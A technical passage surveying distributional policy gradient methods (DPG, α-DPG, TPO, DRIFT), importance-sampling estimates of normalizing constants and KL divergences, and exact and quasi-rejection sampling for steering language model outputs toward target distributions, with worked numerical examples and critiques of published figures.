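The DPG step also has the side effect of raising the probability of the wrong answer, A, from 10% to 10.4%. A's score falls by 0.10, but B's falls by 0.20, and some of B's lost probability goes to A. The step still improves DPG's objective, reducing forward KL from 0.385 to 0.288. Later steps make A less likely, but a developer who stopped early would have a more varied model that is wrong slightly more often.

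These averages are exact, but in practice DPG estimates them from samples, and D, the answer with the largest pseudo-reward, is sampled least often. More than a third of 50-sample batches would contain no D, so DPG would have no example of it to reinforce in those batches.

### A separate target for every prompt

So far the model has had one target. An assistant, a translator or a theorem prover needs one for each prompt. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, extended DPG to this case. For a yes-or-no test b(y, x) that may depend on the prompt x, they define

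pₓ(y) = a(y|x) b(y, x)/Zₓ

and train one model to minimize the cross-entropy from pₓ to π(·|x), averaged over prompts. A single network has to serve all the targets, so what it learns from one prompt affects the others.

DPG could ignore the constant Z, but Zₓ matters when each prompt x has its own target. Zₓ is the share of the base model's answers to x that pass, so it varies with the difficulty of the prompt. If half the answers pass for one prompt and 1% for another, then without division by Zₓ the first prompt gets 50 times as much weight in the gradient as the second. A model that could match every target exactly would still learn the right distributions, because the weighting doesn't change the optimum for any prompt, but a real model with limited capacity and training time would mostly learn the easy prompts.

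Conditional DPG proceeds as follows:

1. Sample a batch of prompts.
2. For each prompt, sample several answers from the current model and estimate Zₓ as their average of Pₓ(y)/π(y|x).
3. Shuffle all the answers together and update the model on each with weight Pₓ(y)/(Zₓ π(y|x)).

A small constant added to the estimate of Zₓ prevents division by zero when every answer to a prompt fails. In that case all the weights are zero and the prompt has no effect in that round.

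Korbak and colleagues compared this with a version that uses one running average in place of all the Zₓ. The task was to translate English into French while writing numbers as digits ("2" instead of "deux"). The small T5 model they started from did this in 0.6% of cases. Conditional DPG raised the share to about 70%, far higher than the version with a single constant. The test for digits was a table lookup and the training used no reference translations, so the improvement came entirely from reweighting the model's own output.

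### Other divergences and α-DPG

The step from a divergence to a weighted update works for more than forward KL. An f-divergence is any divergence of the form

D(π‖p) = Σ p(y) f(π(y)/p(y))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. With f(t) = −log t, this is forward KL, and with f(t) = t log t it is reverse KL. Differentiating the sum with respect to the model's parameters gives Σ f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇π(y), and since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y),

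∇D(π‖p) = average of f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇log π(y) over samples from π

Go and colleagues prove this in general, including for targets that give some outputs zero probability, and call the resulting method f-DPG. Each divergence has its own pseudo-reward, −f′(π(y)/p(y)). For forward KL, it is p(y)/π(y), which is never negative but can become very large when the model gives an output much less probability than the target does. For reverse KL, it is log(p(y)/π(y)) plus a constant, which grows slowly for such outputs and falls without limit as the target probability of an output approaches zero. With the tilted target, the reverse KL pseudo-reward gives the usual update of KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

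Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of f-divergences with a setting α between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, α-DPG, has the pseudo-reward

((p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)

At α = 0, the pseudo-reward is p(y)/π(y) − 1, which gives the forward-KL update. As α rises, the exponent 1 − α shrinks the differences among correct answers. In practice, the algorithm drops the constant factor 1/(1 − α), caps the largest values, and subtracts the average of the other samples for the same prompt. The table gives the drifted model's pseudo-rewards without the constant factor, before capping and subtraction.

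| α | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.25 | +2.75 | +4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.13 | +0.94 | +1.24 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| 0.999 | −1 | −0.0003 | +0.0013 | +0.0016 |

At α = 0.999, the pseudo-reward is practically −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which is the verifier's reward minus 1. Subtracting the average cancels that constant, so the update is almost identical to one using the verifier's reward. The family therefore ranges from forward KL to plain verifier reward.

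In theory, the divergence approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1. But the reverse KL from any real language model to a filtered target is infinite, because the model always assigns some probability to wrong answers. Dropping the factor 1/(1 − α) keeps the values finite and leaves the verifier reward. The method at high α is therefore not another way to fit the target of KL-penalized training, a tilted distribution that allows some wrong answers.

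Intermediate values of α can avoid the side effect of the forward-KL step. Under the same assumptions as before, one exact step at α = 0.5 lowers A from 10% to 9.3% and raises C from 8% to 8.9% and D from 2% to 2.1%. At α = 0.9, C and D shrink again, much as they do under the verifier reward. The α at which they start to shrink depends on how far the model has drifted, so these values can't be used to set α in general.

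Kruszewski and colleagues also simplify sampling by drawing answers from the model being trained instead of a separate adaptive proposal, which would require keeping a second copy of a 7-billion-parameter network in memory. Without the adaptive proposal, they need the cap on pseudo-rewards to keep training stable at low α.

### Training on the answers that pass

A simpler recipe predates most of this work. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples many answers from the base model, throws away those that fail the test, and trains on the rest with ordinary cross-entropy. Kruszewski and colleagues show that it minimizes forward KL to the filtered target. With a as the proposal, the weight p(y)/a(y) is 1/Z for a passing answer and 0 for a failing one, so

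average of (p(y)/a(y)) ∇log π(y) over samples from a = (1/Z) × (average of v(y) ∇log π(y) over samples from a)

which is the fine-tuning update up to a constant. In the four-answer example, 20 typical samples from the base model would be ten As, six Bs, three Cs and one D. After filtering, the ten that remain are already in the target's proportions.

The factor 1/Zₓ differs between prompts, so pooling all the passing answers gives easy prompts more influence, exactly as in DPG with a single constant. Keeping the same number of passing answers for each prompt removes this imbalance.

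Kruszewski and colleagues name two differences between DPG and this recipe. DPG samples from an improving model, so fewer of its samples fail. It also draws new samples throughout training, while the recipe reuses a fixed pool that the model can memorize. Khalifa and colleagues ran into both problems when they used the recipe to make GPT-2 include the word "amazing". Generating a million texts with GPT-2 took about 48 hours, and only 4,600 contained the word. They set 500 of these aside for validation and trained on the rest. The validation loss was lowest when 56% of the model's texts contained the word. Further training raised both this share and the loss, a sign that the model was memorizing its examples.

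The validation texts are samples from the target, so the loss on them estimates CE(p, π), and the model with the lowest loss also has the lowest estimated forward KL. Failing the constraint in 44% of texts adds log(1/0.56), or about 0.58, to that divergence, compared with about 5.4 for the base model's failures. Training had removed most of the penalty, and the remainder was apparently smaller than the damage that further training did to the rest of the distribution. Khalifa and colleagues take the remaining failures as a hint that some constraints are hard to impose strictly without moving far from the base model. With only 4,100 training texts, the failures could equally reflect a shortage of data.

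Another option is to generate new answers from the partly trained model, as Chen and colleagues did to reduce forgetting, and filter those. Without an importance weight, this keeps the original target only if the correct answers are still in their old proportions. Filtering the drifted model's answers gives B, C and D in the proportions 40:4:1, and training on them preserves the drift. Weighting each passing answer by a(y)/π(y) restores the original proportions of 6:3:1 and makes the method equivalent to DPG.

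### Fitting reweighted answers in 2026

Two methods from 2026 also build a target by reweighting samples and fit it by cross-entropy, although neither comes from the research on distributional control.

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, starts from the complaint that a policy gradient settles two questions at once: which answers should gain probability, and how far the parameters should move. His method, TPO, separates them. For each prompt it samples a group of answers from the current model, typically 8 or 16, and scores them. It then:

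1. rescales the scores within the group to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, giving uᵢ for answer i;
2. takes the current model's probabilities for these answers and rescales them to add up to 1, giving gᵢ;
3. sets a target tᵢ proportional to gᵢ exp(uᵢ);
4. holds the target fixed and trains the model's rescaled probabilities to match it by cross-entropy.

This minimizes forward KL from the target to the model, but only over the sampled answers. The gradient with respect to an answer's log-probability is the model's current share for that answer minus tᵢ, so it is zero once the model matches the target. DPG with its baseline has the same property, because p/π − 1 is zero for every sample when π equals p. Advantage-weighted regression, an older method, lacks this property because it multiplies each sample's log-probability by a fixed exponential weight. If all the answers in a group fail,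 their scores are equal, so the target equals the current model and the group has no effect on the first pass.

The factor gᵢ is essential. In one test, a small network had to output a sequence of ten binary tokens in the right order and earned a reward only if the whole sequence was correct. TPO ended with an error rate of 7.4%. The error rate stayed above 99% without gᵢ in the target, or with the same scores used as plain policy-gradient weights.

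TPO's target reweights the current model, whereas DPG's target reweights the base model. If the drifted model's group consists of one sample each of A, B, C and D, TPO's target cuts A to about 1% but leaves the correct answers at 40:4:1. Each round starts from the model produced by the last one, without reference to the original proportions. TPO therefore maximizes reward in well-controlled steps, and the usual argument that forward KL preserves the base model's variety does not apply to it.

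The formula may also behave badly for long answers. Log-probabilities of whole texts can differ by tens of nats, which would give the most likely answer in a group nearly all of gᵢ. With 16 answers and yes-or-no scores, the factor exp(uᵢ) can favour a correct answer over a wrong one by at most about 62 to 1, too little to offset such a gap. However, Kaddour reports that TPO learned faster than GRPO on language models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. He acknowledges that TPO can only redistribute probability among the answers it has sampled, and that rescaling the scores can inflate a trivial difference, such as one answer scoring 0.001 and the rest 0.

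DRIFT, by Mu and colleagues, keeps the base model as its reference and gives up fresh samples instead. It is meant for conversations in which a model answers a question, receives a fixed message such as "Incorrect, please try again" after each wrong answer, and has up to five attempts. Reinforcement learning has to generate such conversations again for every update. DRIFT generates them once, from the initial model, and gives each conversation a return R. The return is γ^(L−1) if attempt L is correct, with γ below 1 so that early success counts for more, minus a penalty for repeating the same answer. The weight of a conversation is

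exp(R/β)/Z

where Z is estimated as the average of exp(R/β) over the conversations for the same question. This is the ratio of the tilted target to the base model, so cross-entropy training with these weights minimizes forward KL to the tilted target. It is a softer form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The setting that worked best was β = 0.1. If γ were 0.9, success on the first attempt would then count 2.7 times as much as success on the second.

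The exact objective derived in DRIFT would train the model on every answer in a successful conversation, including the wrong ones that came before the right one. Mu and colleagues instead train only on the final answer, with the earlier attempts as context. On 500 mathematics problems, this gave higher accuracy than training on all the answers with the same data and weights. Exact distribution matching did worse because its target inherits the base model's early mistakes.

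Dividing by Z makes the weights average 1 for every question, so if a question is so hard that every conversation fails with the same return, each conversation still has a weight of 1. As Mu and colleagues describe the algorithm, the model would then train on its own wrong answers. DPG with a filtered target and TPO don't update the model on such a question, at least at first.

Fixed samples also limit what DRIFT can learn, since it can only strengthen behaviour that the initial model already showed. Mu and colleagues generated new conversations from a partly trained model and found a modest gain. Refreshing the samples this way requires correcting for their new source, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Without that correction, if the first stage had reached its target and the second used the same weights, the reward would be counted twice and the model would fit a target with half the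 intended β.

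## Estimating gradients, normalizing constants and divergences

Forward KL is an average over the target p, which nobody can sample directly. DPG therefore draws samples from a proposal q and weights them by P(y)/q(y). It uses the same weighted samples to estimate the gradient, the normalizing constant Z and the divergence from the target. All three estimates become unreliable when q rarely produces outputs that are common under p.

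### How many samples the weights require

If a filtered target requires a word that occurs in one in 100,000 base-model outputs, KL(p‖a) = −log Z is 11.5 nats. A batch of 2,048 samples from the base model contains 0.02 outputs with the word on average. About 98% of batches contain none, so every weight is zero and the model doesn't change.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved a general version of this result in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. Importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL(p‖q)) samples, and much smaller samples fail for at least some averages, including the average of the weights, which is the estimate of Z. For the rare word, the KL is 11.5, and exp(11.5) is about 100,000, the average number of base-model samples needed for one hit. Estimating Z with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 hits, or ten million samples.

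The threshold is less sharp when log(p(y)/q(y)) varies among outputs from the target. Suppose q tosses a fair coin 100 times and p tosses a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. KL(p‖q) is 8.2, which suggests about 3,700 samples, but the log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9. Moving one standard deviation either way gives a range of 77 to about 180,000 samples. Each toss adds to the divergence, as each token does in a text, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length. An average divergence of 0.05 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 200 tokens, or about 22,000 samples.

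An adaptive proposal needs fewer samples as it approaches the target. Korbak and colleagues trained GPT-2 to mention "WikiLeaks", a word they found in one in 100,000 outputs from the base model, and estimated a final KL(p‖π) of 2.21. If that figure is right, the trained model needs about nine samples, compared with 100,000 for the base model. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest choosing proposals by minimizing KL(p‖q), which gives some theoretical support to GDC's rule for replacing the proposal.

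Studying a small part of the target takes more samples. The number needed to estimate the probability of a set of outputs A to within a given percentage depends on the divergence from p restricted to A, not from p as a whole. With the base model as the proposal, a writing style that makes up 1% of the filtered target therefore needs 100 times as many samples. For the rare word, this means drawing ten million samples to expect one example of the style. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates these bounds for rare events and adds a simple necessary and sufficient condition for the estimates to converge.

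### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) describes how many equally weighted samples a weighted sample is worth. With weights wᵢ = P(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ), the usual formula is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n when all n weights are equal and is close to 1 when a single weight dominates. For a filtered target with the base model as the proposal, it is the number of samples that pass the filter. In the four-answer example where C and D together should make up half of all answers, C and D each have weight 4, and A and B each have weight 1. A sample of 20,000 from the base model then has an effective sample size of about 12,800.

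In a large sample, this ESS is close to n divided by the average of (p/q)² over samples from q. That average is one plus the chi-squared divergence between target and proposal. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses this divergence to bound the required sample size. For the coins, the average is 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million, far more than 3,700, the sample size estimated from KL. Chatterjee and Diaconis use coins like these to show that sample sizes based on the variance can be unnecessarily large.

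*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives an alternative based on KL. It rescales the weights to sum to 1, measures their KL divergence from equal weights, and divides n by the exponential of that divergence. The half-and-half sample has an effective sample size of 16,000 by this measure.

### Estimating Z and the divergence

From n proposal samples, Khalifa and colleagues estimate Z by the average weight:

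Ẑ = (1/n) Σ P(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

They then estimate forward KL by

−log Ẑ + (1/Ẑ) × (1/n) Σ (P(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)) log(P(yᵢ)/π(yᵢ))

Ẑ is unbiased if q can produce everything in the target, so its average over many batches approaches the true value, but the estimate from a single batch can be far off. For the word that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, a batch of 2,048 gives Ẑ = 0 about 98% of the time. Otherwise Ẑ is at least 1/2,048, which is about 49 times the true value.

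The divergence estimate is biased even when Ẑ is not, because it uses log Ẑ and 1/Ẑ. Random error in Ẑ makes −log Ẑ too high on average, and infinite if every sample in the batch has zero weight. Errors in the 1/Ẑ term can push the total down. Khalifa and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging Ẑ over all batches so far. This works because Z stays the same while the model and proposal change, and later proposals should give better estimates.

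More batches do not help if they all miss the same part of the target. Suppose the target assigns two answers probability 0.5 each and the model assigns them 0.999 and 0.001, so that KL(p‖π) is 2.76. If we use the model as the proposal and draw 100 samples, there is a 90% chance that all of them are the first answer. Every weight is then 0.5/0.999, and Ẑ is about 0.5. The estimated divergence is exactly zero because the sample misses half the target and Ẑ is too small by the same factor, so the two errors cancel.

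An independent estimate of Z would reveal the problem. With the correct Z of 1, the same samples give a divergence of −0.35, but a divergence cannot be negative. Bounds on Z from sequential Monte Carlo, covered later, can provide such a check.

When the proposal is the model itself, the estimate equals the KL divergence of the rescaled weights from equal weights, so it always lies between 0 and log n. With a batch of 512 samples, the estimate can't exceed about 6.2 nats, however far the model is from the target.

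### Checking the published divergences

For a filtered target, KL(p‖a) equals −log Z, where Z is the frequency of the required property in samples from a. This frequency can therefore be used to check the KL estimates that Korbak and colleagues report for the untrained model.

| Required property | Frequency in base model | −log of frequency | Reported KL(p‖a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 17% | 1.77 | 2.06 |
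| Negative sentiment | 13% | 2.04 | 2.14 |
| A politics word | 7% | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| A science word | 6% | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| "amazing" | 0.01% | 9.21 | 6.02 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 0.001% | 11.51 | 8.54 |

The estimates are good for common properties and apparently much too low for rare words, but the frequencies used to check them are uncertain. Khalifa and colleagues give the frequency of "amazing" as one text in 1,000, but 4,600 of their million GPT-2 samples contained it. These frequencies imply divergences of 6.9 and 5.4, so the estimate of 6.02 may be about right. For "WikiLeaks", the higher of their two frequencies, 8 in 100,000, still implies a divergence of 9.4, more than the reported 8.54.

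The value 8.54 is the natural logarithm of 5,120, and the training batches had 512 samples. One hit in ten batches would give this value, but the paper does not say how many samples were used to estimate it.

Some of the estimates for other models cannot be correct. A model trained with a KL penalty to include the word "WikiLeaks" did so in 68% of its texts, and its reported KL(p‖π) was 0.00. Because the other 32% lacked the word, the true value is at least log(1/0.68), or 0.39. In the experiment that combined gender balance with a required topic of science, the untrained model also scored 0.00, which would mean it already matched the target. The trained models met the constraints much better but scored 1.41 and 1.52. These divergence estimates are therefore weak evidence for ranking methods on rare or combined constraints.

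### Why the usual warnings fail

Developers often judge an importance-sampling estimate by its estimated variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test is flawed, because the estimated variance will probably fall below the chosen tolerance by some sample size that depends only on that tolerance, however different p and q are. In their coin example, the estimated error stays fairly small while the actual error is large. They expect estimates of KL to fail similarly, because they also depend on a good weighted sample.

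Effective sample size (ESS) has the same weakness. In the two-answer example, 100 samples of the first answer have equal weights, so the ESS is 100, the maximum, even though the samples miss half the target.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only if this average is small, for example below 0.01. For a filtered target with the base model as the proposal, that means at least about 100 passing outputs. Their test detects the failure in the coin example, but it also misses a mode that no sample has reached. In their counterexample, q chooses uniformly among N outputs and p puts about half its probability on one of them, so the sampled weights usually look equal until the sample size is comparable to N.

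Detecting such a gap requires information from outside the sample. Khalifa and colleagues note that the original version of DPG evaluated its proposal on a held-out validation set, which GDC does not have. Correct answers from another source could be used to check whether the model has nearly stopped producing them, but they could be used to measure the divergence only if they followed the target distribution.

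### Deriving the baseline

Gradient estimates are noisy even with a good proposal. In the on-policy form of DPG, where the samples come from the model, each output has a nonnegative weight P(y)/π(y). When the model matches the target, every weight equals Z, and each sampled output contributes a gradient term that raises its own probability. These terms cancel on average but not in a finite batch, which leaves noise in the gradient.

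A baseline removes this noise. The average of ∇log π(y) over the model's samples is zero, so subtracting a constant from the weight leaves the average update unchanged. The natural constant is the average weight, which is always Z, as shown earlier. The new weight, P(y)/π(y) − Z, is zero for every output when the model matches the target. Because Z stays fixed during training, developers can combine estimates of it from the whole run, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they have to keep re-estimating the average reward as it changes.

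When the samples come from a separate proposal q, subtracting Z itself would bias the update, because ∇log π(y) does not generally average to zero under q. Korbak and colleagues correct for this with another importance weight and subtract Zπ(y)/q(y). The average of the subtracted term is

Z × Σ q(y) × (π(y)/q(y)) ∇log π(y) = Z × Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = 0

The off-policy update is therefore proportional to

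((P(y) − Zπ(y))/q(y)) ∇log π(y)

The weight is positive for outputs to which the model gives too little probability and negative for those to which it gives too much. After division by Z, its average absolute value is twice the total variation distance between p and π. An error in the estimate of Z adds noise to this update but no bias, provided the estimate doesn't depend on the current samples.

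### What the baseline achieved

Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline by training GPT-2 to include "amazing" in every text. With a batch size of 256, the model needed 1 million samples to include the word half the time with the baseline, and never reached 50% without it. With the baseline and a batch size of 2,048, it needed 4 million samples. The smaller batches used a quarter of the samples but about twice as many updates (roughly 3,900 against 2,000), so training with them might not finish sooner on hardware that processes large batches efficiently.

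The benefit was smaller at a batch size of 512. The baseline improved constraint satisfaction on seven of ten tasks and the estimated KL(p‖π) on nine. The largest gain in satisfaction was 4 percentage points. The largest loss was on political words, where satisfaction fell from 58% to 49% while the estimated divergence improved from 2.70 to 2.01. Each run took about five days on two GPUs, and the results have no error bars. In a separate comparison on two tasks with three random seeds, gradient variance was lower with the baseline, which is more direct evidence that it works as intended.

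### Four answers per prompt

With one target per prompt, each prompt x has its own Zₓ, which must be estimated from far fewer samples. Kruszewski and colleagues use the same four answers to estimate Zₓ and compute the α-DPG update. If 5% of the base model's proofs of a theorem pass, all four fail 81% of the time at the start of training, in which case the theorem contributes nothing to the update. If one passes, the estimate is 0.25, five times the true value. On average, this theorem has less than a fifth of the influence it would have with the correct Zₓ.

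Using the same answers twice also caps the estimated ratio p/π at 4, because the estimate of Zₓ is the average of the four weights and no weight can be more than four times that average. When exactly one answer passes, its ratio is always 4, whether that answer is too rare or too common under the model. The update then reflects only that the answer was correct. It carries information about proportions only when at least two answers pass, which happens in 1.4% of groups at a pass rate of 5%.

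Kruszewski and colleagues also tried estimating Zₓ in advance from 128 base-model samples and found no clear advantage. This suggests errors in Zₓ matter less for their theorem-proving results than the theory might imply. But 128 samples are few for hard theorems, since at a pass rate of 1% they contain no correct proof 28% of the time.

To prevent division by zero, α-DPG raises any estimate of Zₓ below 0.0001 to that value. If all four answers in a group fail, this floor has no other effect, because their pseudo-rewards are equal and the baseline cancels them. But it can cause a large error when Zₓ is estimated in advance. If the true Zₓ is 0.01 but the 128 samples contain no correct proof, the floor makes the ratio p/π 100 times too high for any correct proof the model generates later. If the true Zₓ is below 0.0001, the floor makes the ratio too low for correct proofs.

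The algorithm also clips pseudo-rewards at 10. At α = 0, the forward-KL setting, the cap affects only answers whose estimated p/π is above 11. When Zₓ is estimated from the same four answers, this ratio can't exceed 4, so the cap would never apply in the algorithm as described. Kruszewski and colleagues nevertheless report that training without the cap is unstable at low α. They may have seen this instability with a different estimate of Zₓ.

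When the cap does apply, it changes the objective. The clipped pseudo-reward still corresponds to an f-divergence, in Go and colleagues' terms, so the target remains the optimum if Zₓ is exact. But the cap removes the infinite penalty for losing an output, which is often given as the reason for choosing forward KL. At α = 0, losing a strategy with 1% of the target's probability now adds only about 0.024 to the divergence, compared with 0.010 for reverse KL. The cap matters less at higher α, taking effect only for ratios above 121 at α = 0.5 and above about 26 billion at α = 0.9.

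For each of the four answers, α-DPG subtracts the average pseudo-reward of the other three as a baseline. Leaving out the answer itself normally keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, but here all four pseudo-rewards use the same estimate of Zₓ, so they are not independent.

### Reverse KL needs no target samples

Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so fresh samples need no importance weights. Each sample contributes log(π(y)/p(y)), and the normalizing constant Z only adds a constant that disappears from the gradient. The logarithm also shrinks large ratios, turning a ratio p/π of 1,000 into 6.9.

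Reverse KL does not make rare outputs easier to find. The first batch of 2,048 samples has only a 2% chance of containing the rare word, whichever divergence the developer minimizes. Measuring KL(π‖p) also still requires Z, although lowering it does not. In the two-answer example, 100 samples of the first answer give an estimate of 0.69 with the correct Z, which is close to the true value, but the estimate is zero again if Z is estimated from the same samples.

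Developers using KL-penalized reinforcement learning usually monitor KL(π‖a) instead, which does not involve Z, but they can still get its gradient wrong. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares two formulas for the penalty on each token: k1, which is log(π/a), and k3, which GRPO implementations commonly use. Both have the correct expected value on fresh samples. The correct gradient has two parts, because changing the model changes both the value of the formula and which outputs the model samples. Placing the penalty in the reward keeps only the effect on sampling, and placing it in the loss keeps only the effect on the value.

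| Formula | Placed in | Average gradient | Training on fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | That of KL(a‖π) for each token | Stable |

In the loss, k1 adds noise to the gradient without pulling the model towards the base model. Using k3 in the reward is worse. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the trained model gives it 0.02. As a penalty, k1 is −2.3, which acts as a bonus and makes the token more likely. But k3 is 6.7, so the token is heavily penalized each time the model samples it and becomes even less likely. In the loss, k3 would correctly raise the token's probability, because k3 falls as the token becomes more likely.

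Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science, in relative terms, with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. They attribute the gains to the unbiased gradient. However, the same β may impose a stronger penalty in one case than in the other, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of bias.

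Reverse KL loses its sampling advantage when the samples are out of date. Large training runs often generate answers with an older copy of the model to avoid waiting. An exact correction requires weighting each whole answer by the product of its token ratios, so small differences accumulate. If the log ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, the effective sample size for 1,000-token answers is about 8% of the actual number of answers.

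Implementations therefore usually correct tokens separately or skip the correction, which biases all four versions of the penalty. Shah and colleagues tested them on Qwen3-4B with the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, using three levels of delay between generating answers and training on them. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with the other two versions and without a penalty.

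## Sampling from the target by rejection and Markov chains

A developer can also sample from the target p without training the model, by generating candidate answers at the time of use and discarding some of them. This requires computation for every answer instead of during training, but the answers can follow the target exactly, which none of the trained models described so far achieved.

### Exact rejection sampling

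Rejection sampling, which John von Neumann published in 1951, draws an output y from a proposal q and accepts it with probability P(y)/(βq(y)). If y is rejected, the sampler draws again. The number β must be at least as large as P(y)/q(y) for every y. (Here β is a threshold, not the weight of a KL penalty.)

The chance that one round produces and accepts y is q(y) × P(y)/(βq(y)) = P(y)/β. The proposal cancels, so accepted outputs follow p exactly. Summing over all outputs gives an acceptance rate of Z/β, so each accepted output takes β/Z draws on average.

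For a filtered target with the base model a as the proposal, no ratio exceeds 1, so the threshold β is 1 and the sampler keeps every draw that passes the test, which is half the draws in the four-answer question. For the target in which C and D make up half of all answers, the ratio is 4 for C and D and 1 for A and B. With β = 4, the sampler keeps every C and D and a quarter of the As and Bs, for a total of 40% of all draws.

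The procedure also works for the tilted target. With a verifier as the reward and a penalty weight of 0.5, the sampler keeps every correct answer and 14% of the wrong ones, so the four-answer question takes fewer than two draws per accepted answer. This is harder with a learned reward model because its highest possible score is unknown.

When the base model rarely passes the test, a trained model can be a better proposal, but a high threshold β can cancel its advantage. The drifted model from the discussion of DPG gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.10, 0.80, 0.08 and 0.02. For the filtered target, its ratios P/q are 0, 0.375, 1.875 and 2.5, so β must be 2.5 and the acceptance rate is 0.5/2.5, or 20%. Exact sampling therefore takes an average of five draws per answer, compared with two from the base model, even though the drifted model passes the test 90% of the time. The drifted model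 produces D so rarely that the sampler must reject most of the Bs to keep the proportions right. For a real language model, a single text that the proposal gives too little probability can determine the threshold, and nobody can search all texts to find it.

### Quasi-rejection sampling

Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2022), in *An Approximate Sampler for Energy-Based Models with Divergence Diagnostics*, drop the requirement that β exceed every ratio. Their method, quasi-rejection sampling, accepts y with probability

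min(1, P(y)/(βq(y)))

for any positive β. Texts with a ratio above β are always accepted but still appear too rarely. The accepted outputs follow a distribution proportional to min(P(y), βq(y)). If Z_β is the sum of that expression over all outputs, the acceptance rate is Z_β/β.

The table applies this to the drifted model. Distance means total variation distance from the filtered target.

| β | Share of draws kept | B | C | D | Distance |
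|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1.875 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

Eikema and colleagues prove that raising β never increases any f-divergence between the sampler's distribution and the target. They also prove that the total variation distance is at most the target's probability of the texts whose ratio exceeds β. This bound holds because every other text keeps its full score P(y) and the normalizing constant can only shrink, so none of those texts falls below its target probability.

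The method also works where no finite threshold exists. Eikema (2026), in *A Sampling-Based Exploration of Neural Text Generation Models*, samples from a Poisson distribution with mean 11, using one with mean 10 as the proposal. The ratio of target to proposal probability grows without limit as the count increases, but with β = 3.5 the sampler keeps about 30% of draws and comes within 0.0001 of the target.

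Because the output distribution has an explicit formula, a program can estimate its distance from the target:

(1/2n) Σ |P(yᵢ)/(Zq(yᵢ)) − min(P(yᵢ), βq(yᵢ))/(Z_β q(yᵢ))|

The same n proposal samples work for every β, so a developer can plot distance against acceptance rate and choose β before generating any answers.

This estimate relies on importance weights, so, like the weights themselves, it can't account for answers missing from the sample. In the earlier two-answer example, a sample that misses the second answer gives an estimated distance of zero for every β, although the true distance at β = 0.5 is 0.499.

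Estimating Z independently provides a partial check. For GPT-2 texts that must contain "amazing", Eikema obtained a Z of 0.0025 both from a trained proposal and from a million GPT-2 samples. For "WikiLeaks", the two estimates were 0.00014 and 0.00015. These values imply a KL(p‖a) of 6.0 and about 8.8, close to the 6.02 and 8.54 that Korbak and colleagues had reported, so the reported values were better than the older word frequencies suggested. Constraints on proportions are harder to check, and Eikema calculates that a useful guarantee would take at least 10¹² base-model samples.

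### What trained proposals gain

In the text experiments, Eikema used models already trained towards each target with Khalifa and colleagues' method. The table compares exact rejection from the base model with quasi-rejection from these trained models. The last three columns give the estimated distance when the sampler keeps roughly 10%, 1% and 0.1% of draws.

| Target | Kept by exact rejection from base model | Distance at 10% | Distance at 1% | Distance at 0.1% |
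|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | 0.25% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Contains "WikiLeaks" | 0.014% | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Scientists, half of them women | 0.28% | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Without rejection, the trained model for scientists' biographies had a distance of 0.7, with 69.0% of its texts about scientists and 27.3% about women. At an acceptance rate of 1%, 99.9% of the texts were about scientists and 48.4% about women. Rejection sampling thus corrected most of the shortfall left after training, but it required an average of 100 draws per accepted biography.

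The gain over the base model is large for "WikiLeaks" but modest for the other two targets, where it disappears at the strictest setting. Exact rejection needs about 400 GPT-2 samples for each text with "amazing", while quasi-rejection at 0.1% needs about 1,000 and is still approximate. For the biographies, a developer could keep every female scientist, who make up 0.14% of the base model's output, and about one male scientist in twelve. This would give the required proportions while accepting 0.28% of samples. Eikema compares the two methods only at the 1% setting, where quasi-rejection needs fewer samples.

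Prompting can improve a proposal without further training. Prompts such as "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:" raised GPT-2's acceptance rate about tenfold at a distance of 0.3 from the target. But a proposal can be too poor for the sampler to correct. In an experiment that generated paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back, the distance stayed above 0.4 for one of three sentences, even when the sampler kept only one candidate in 100,000.

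### Average and maximum ratios

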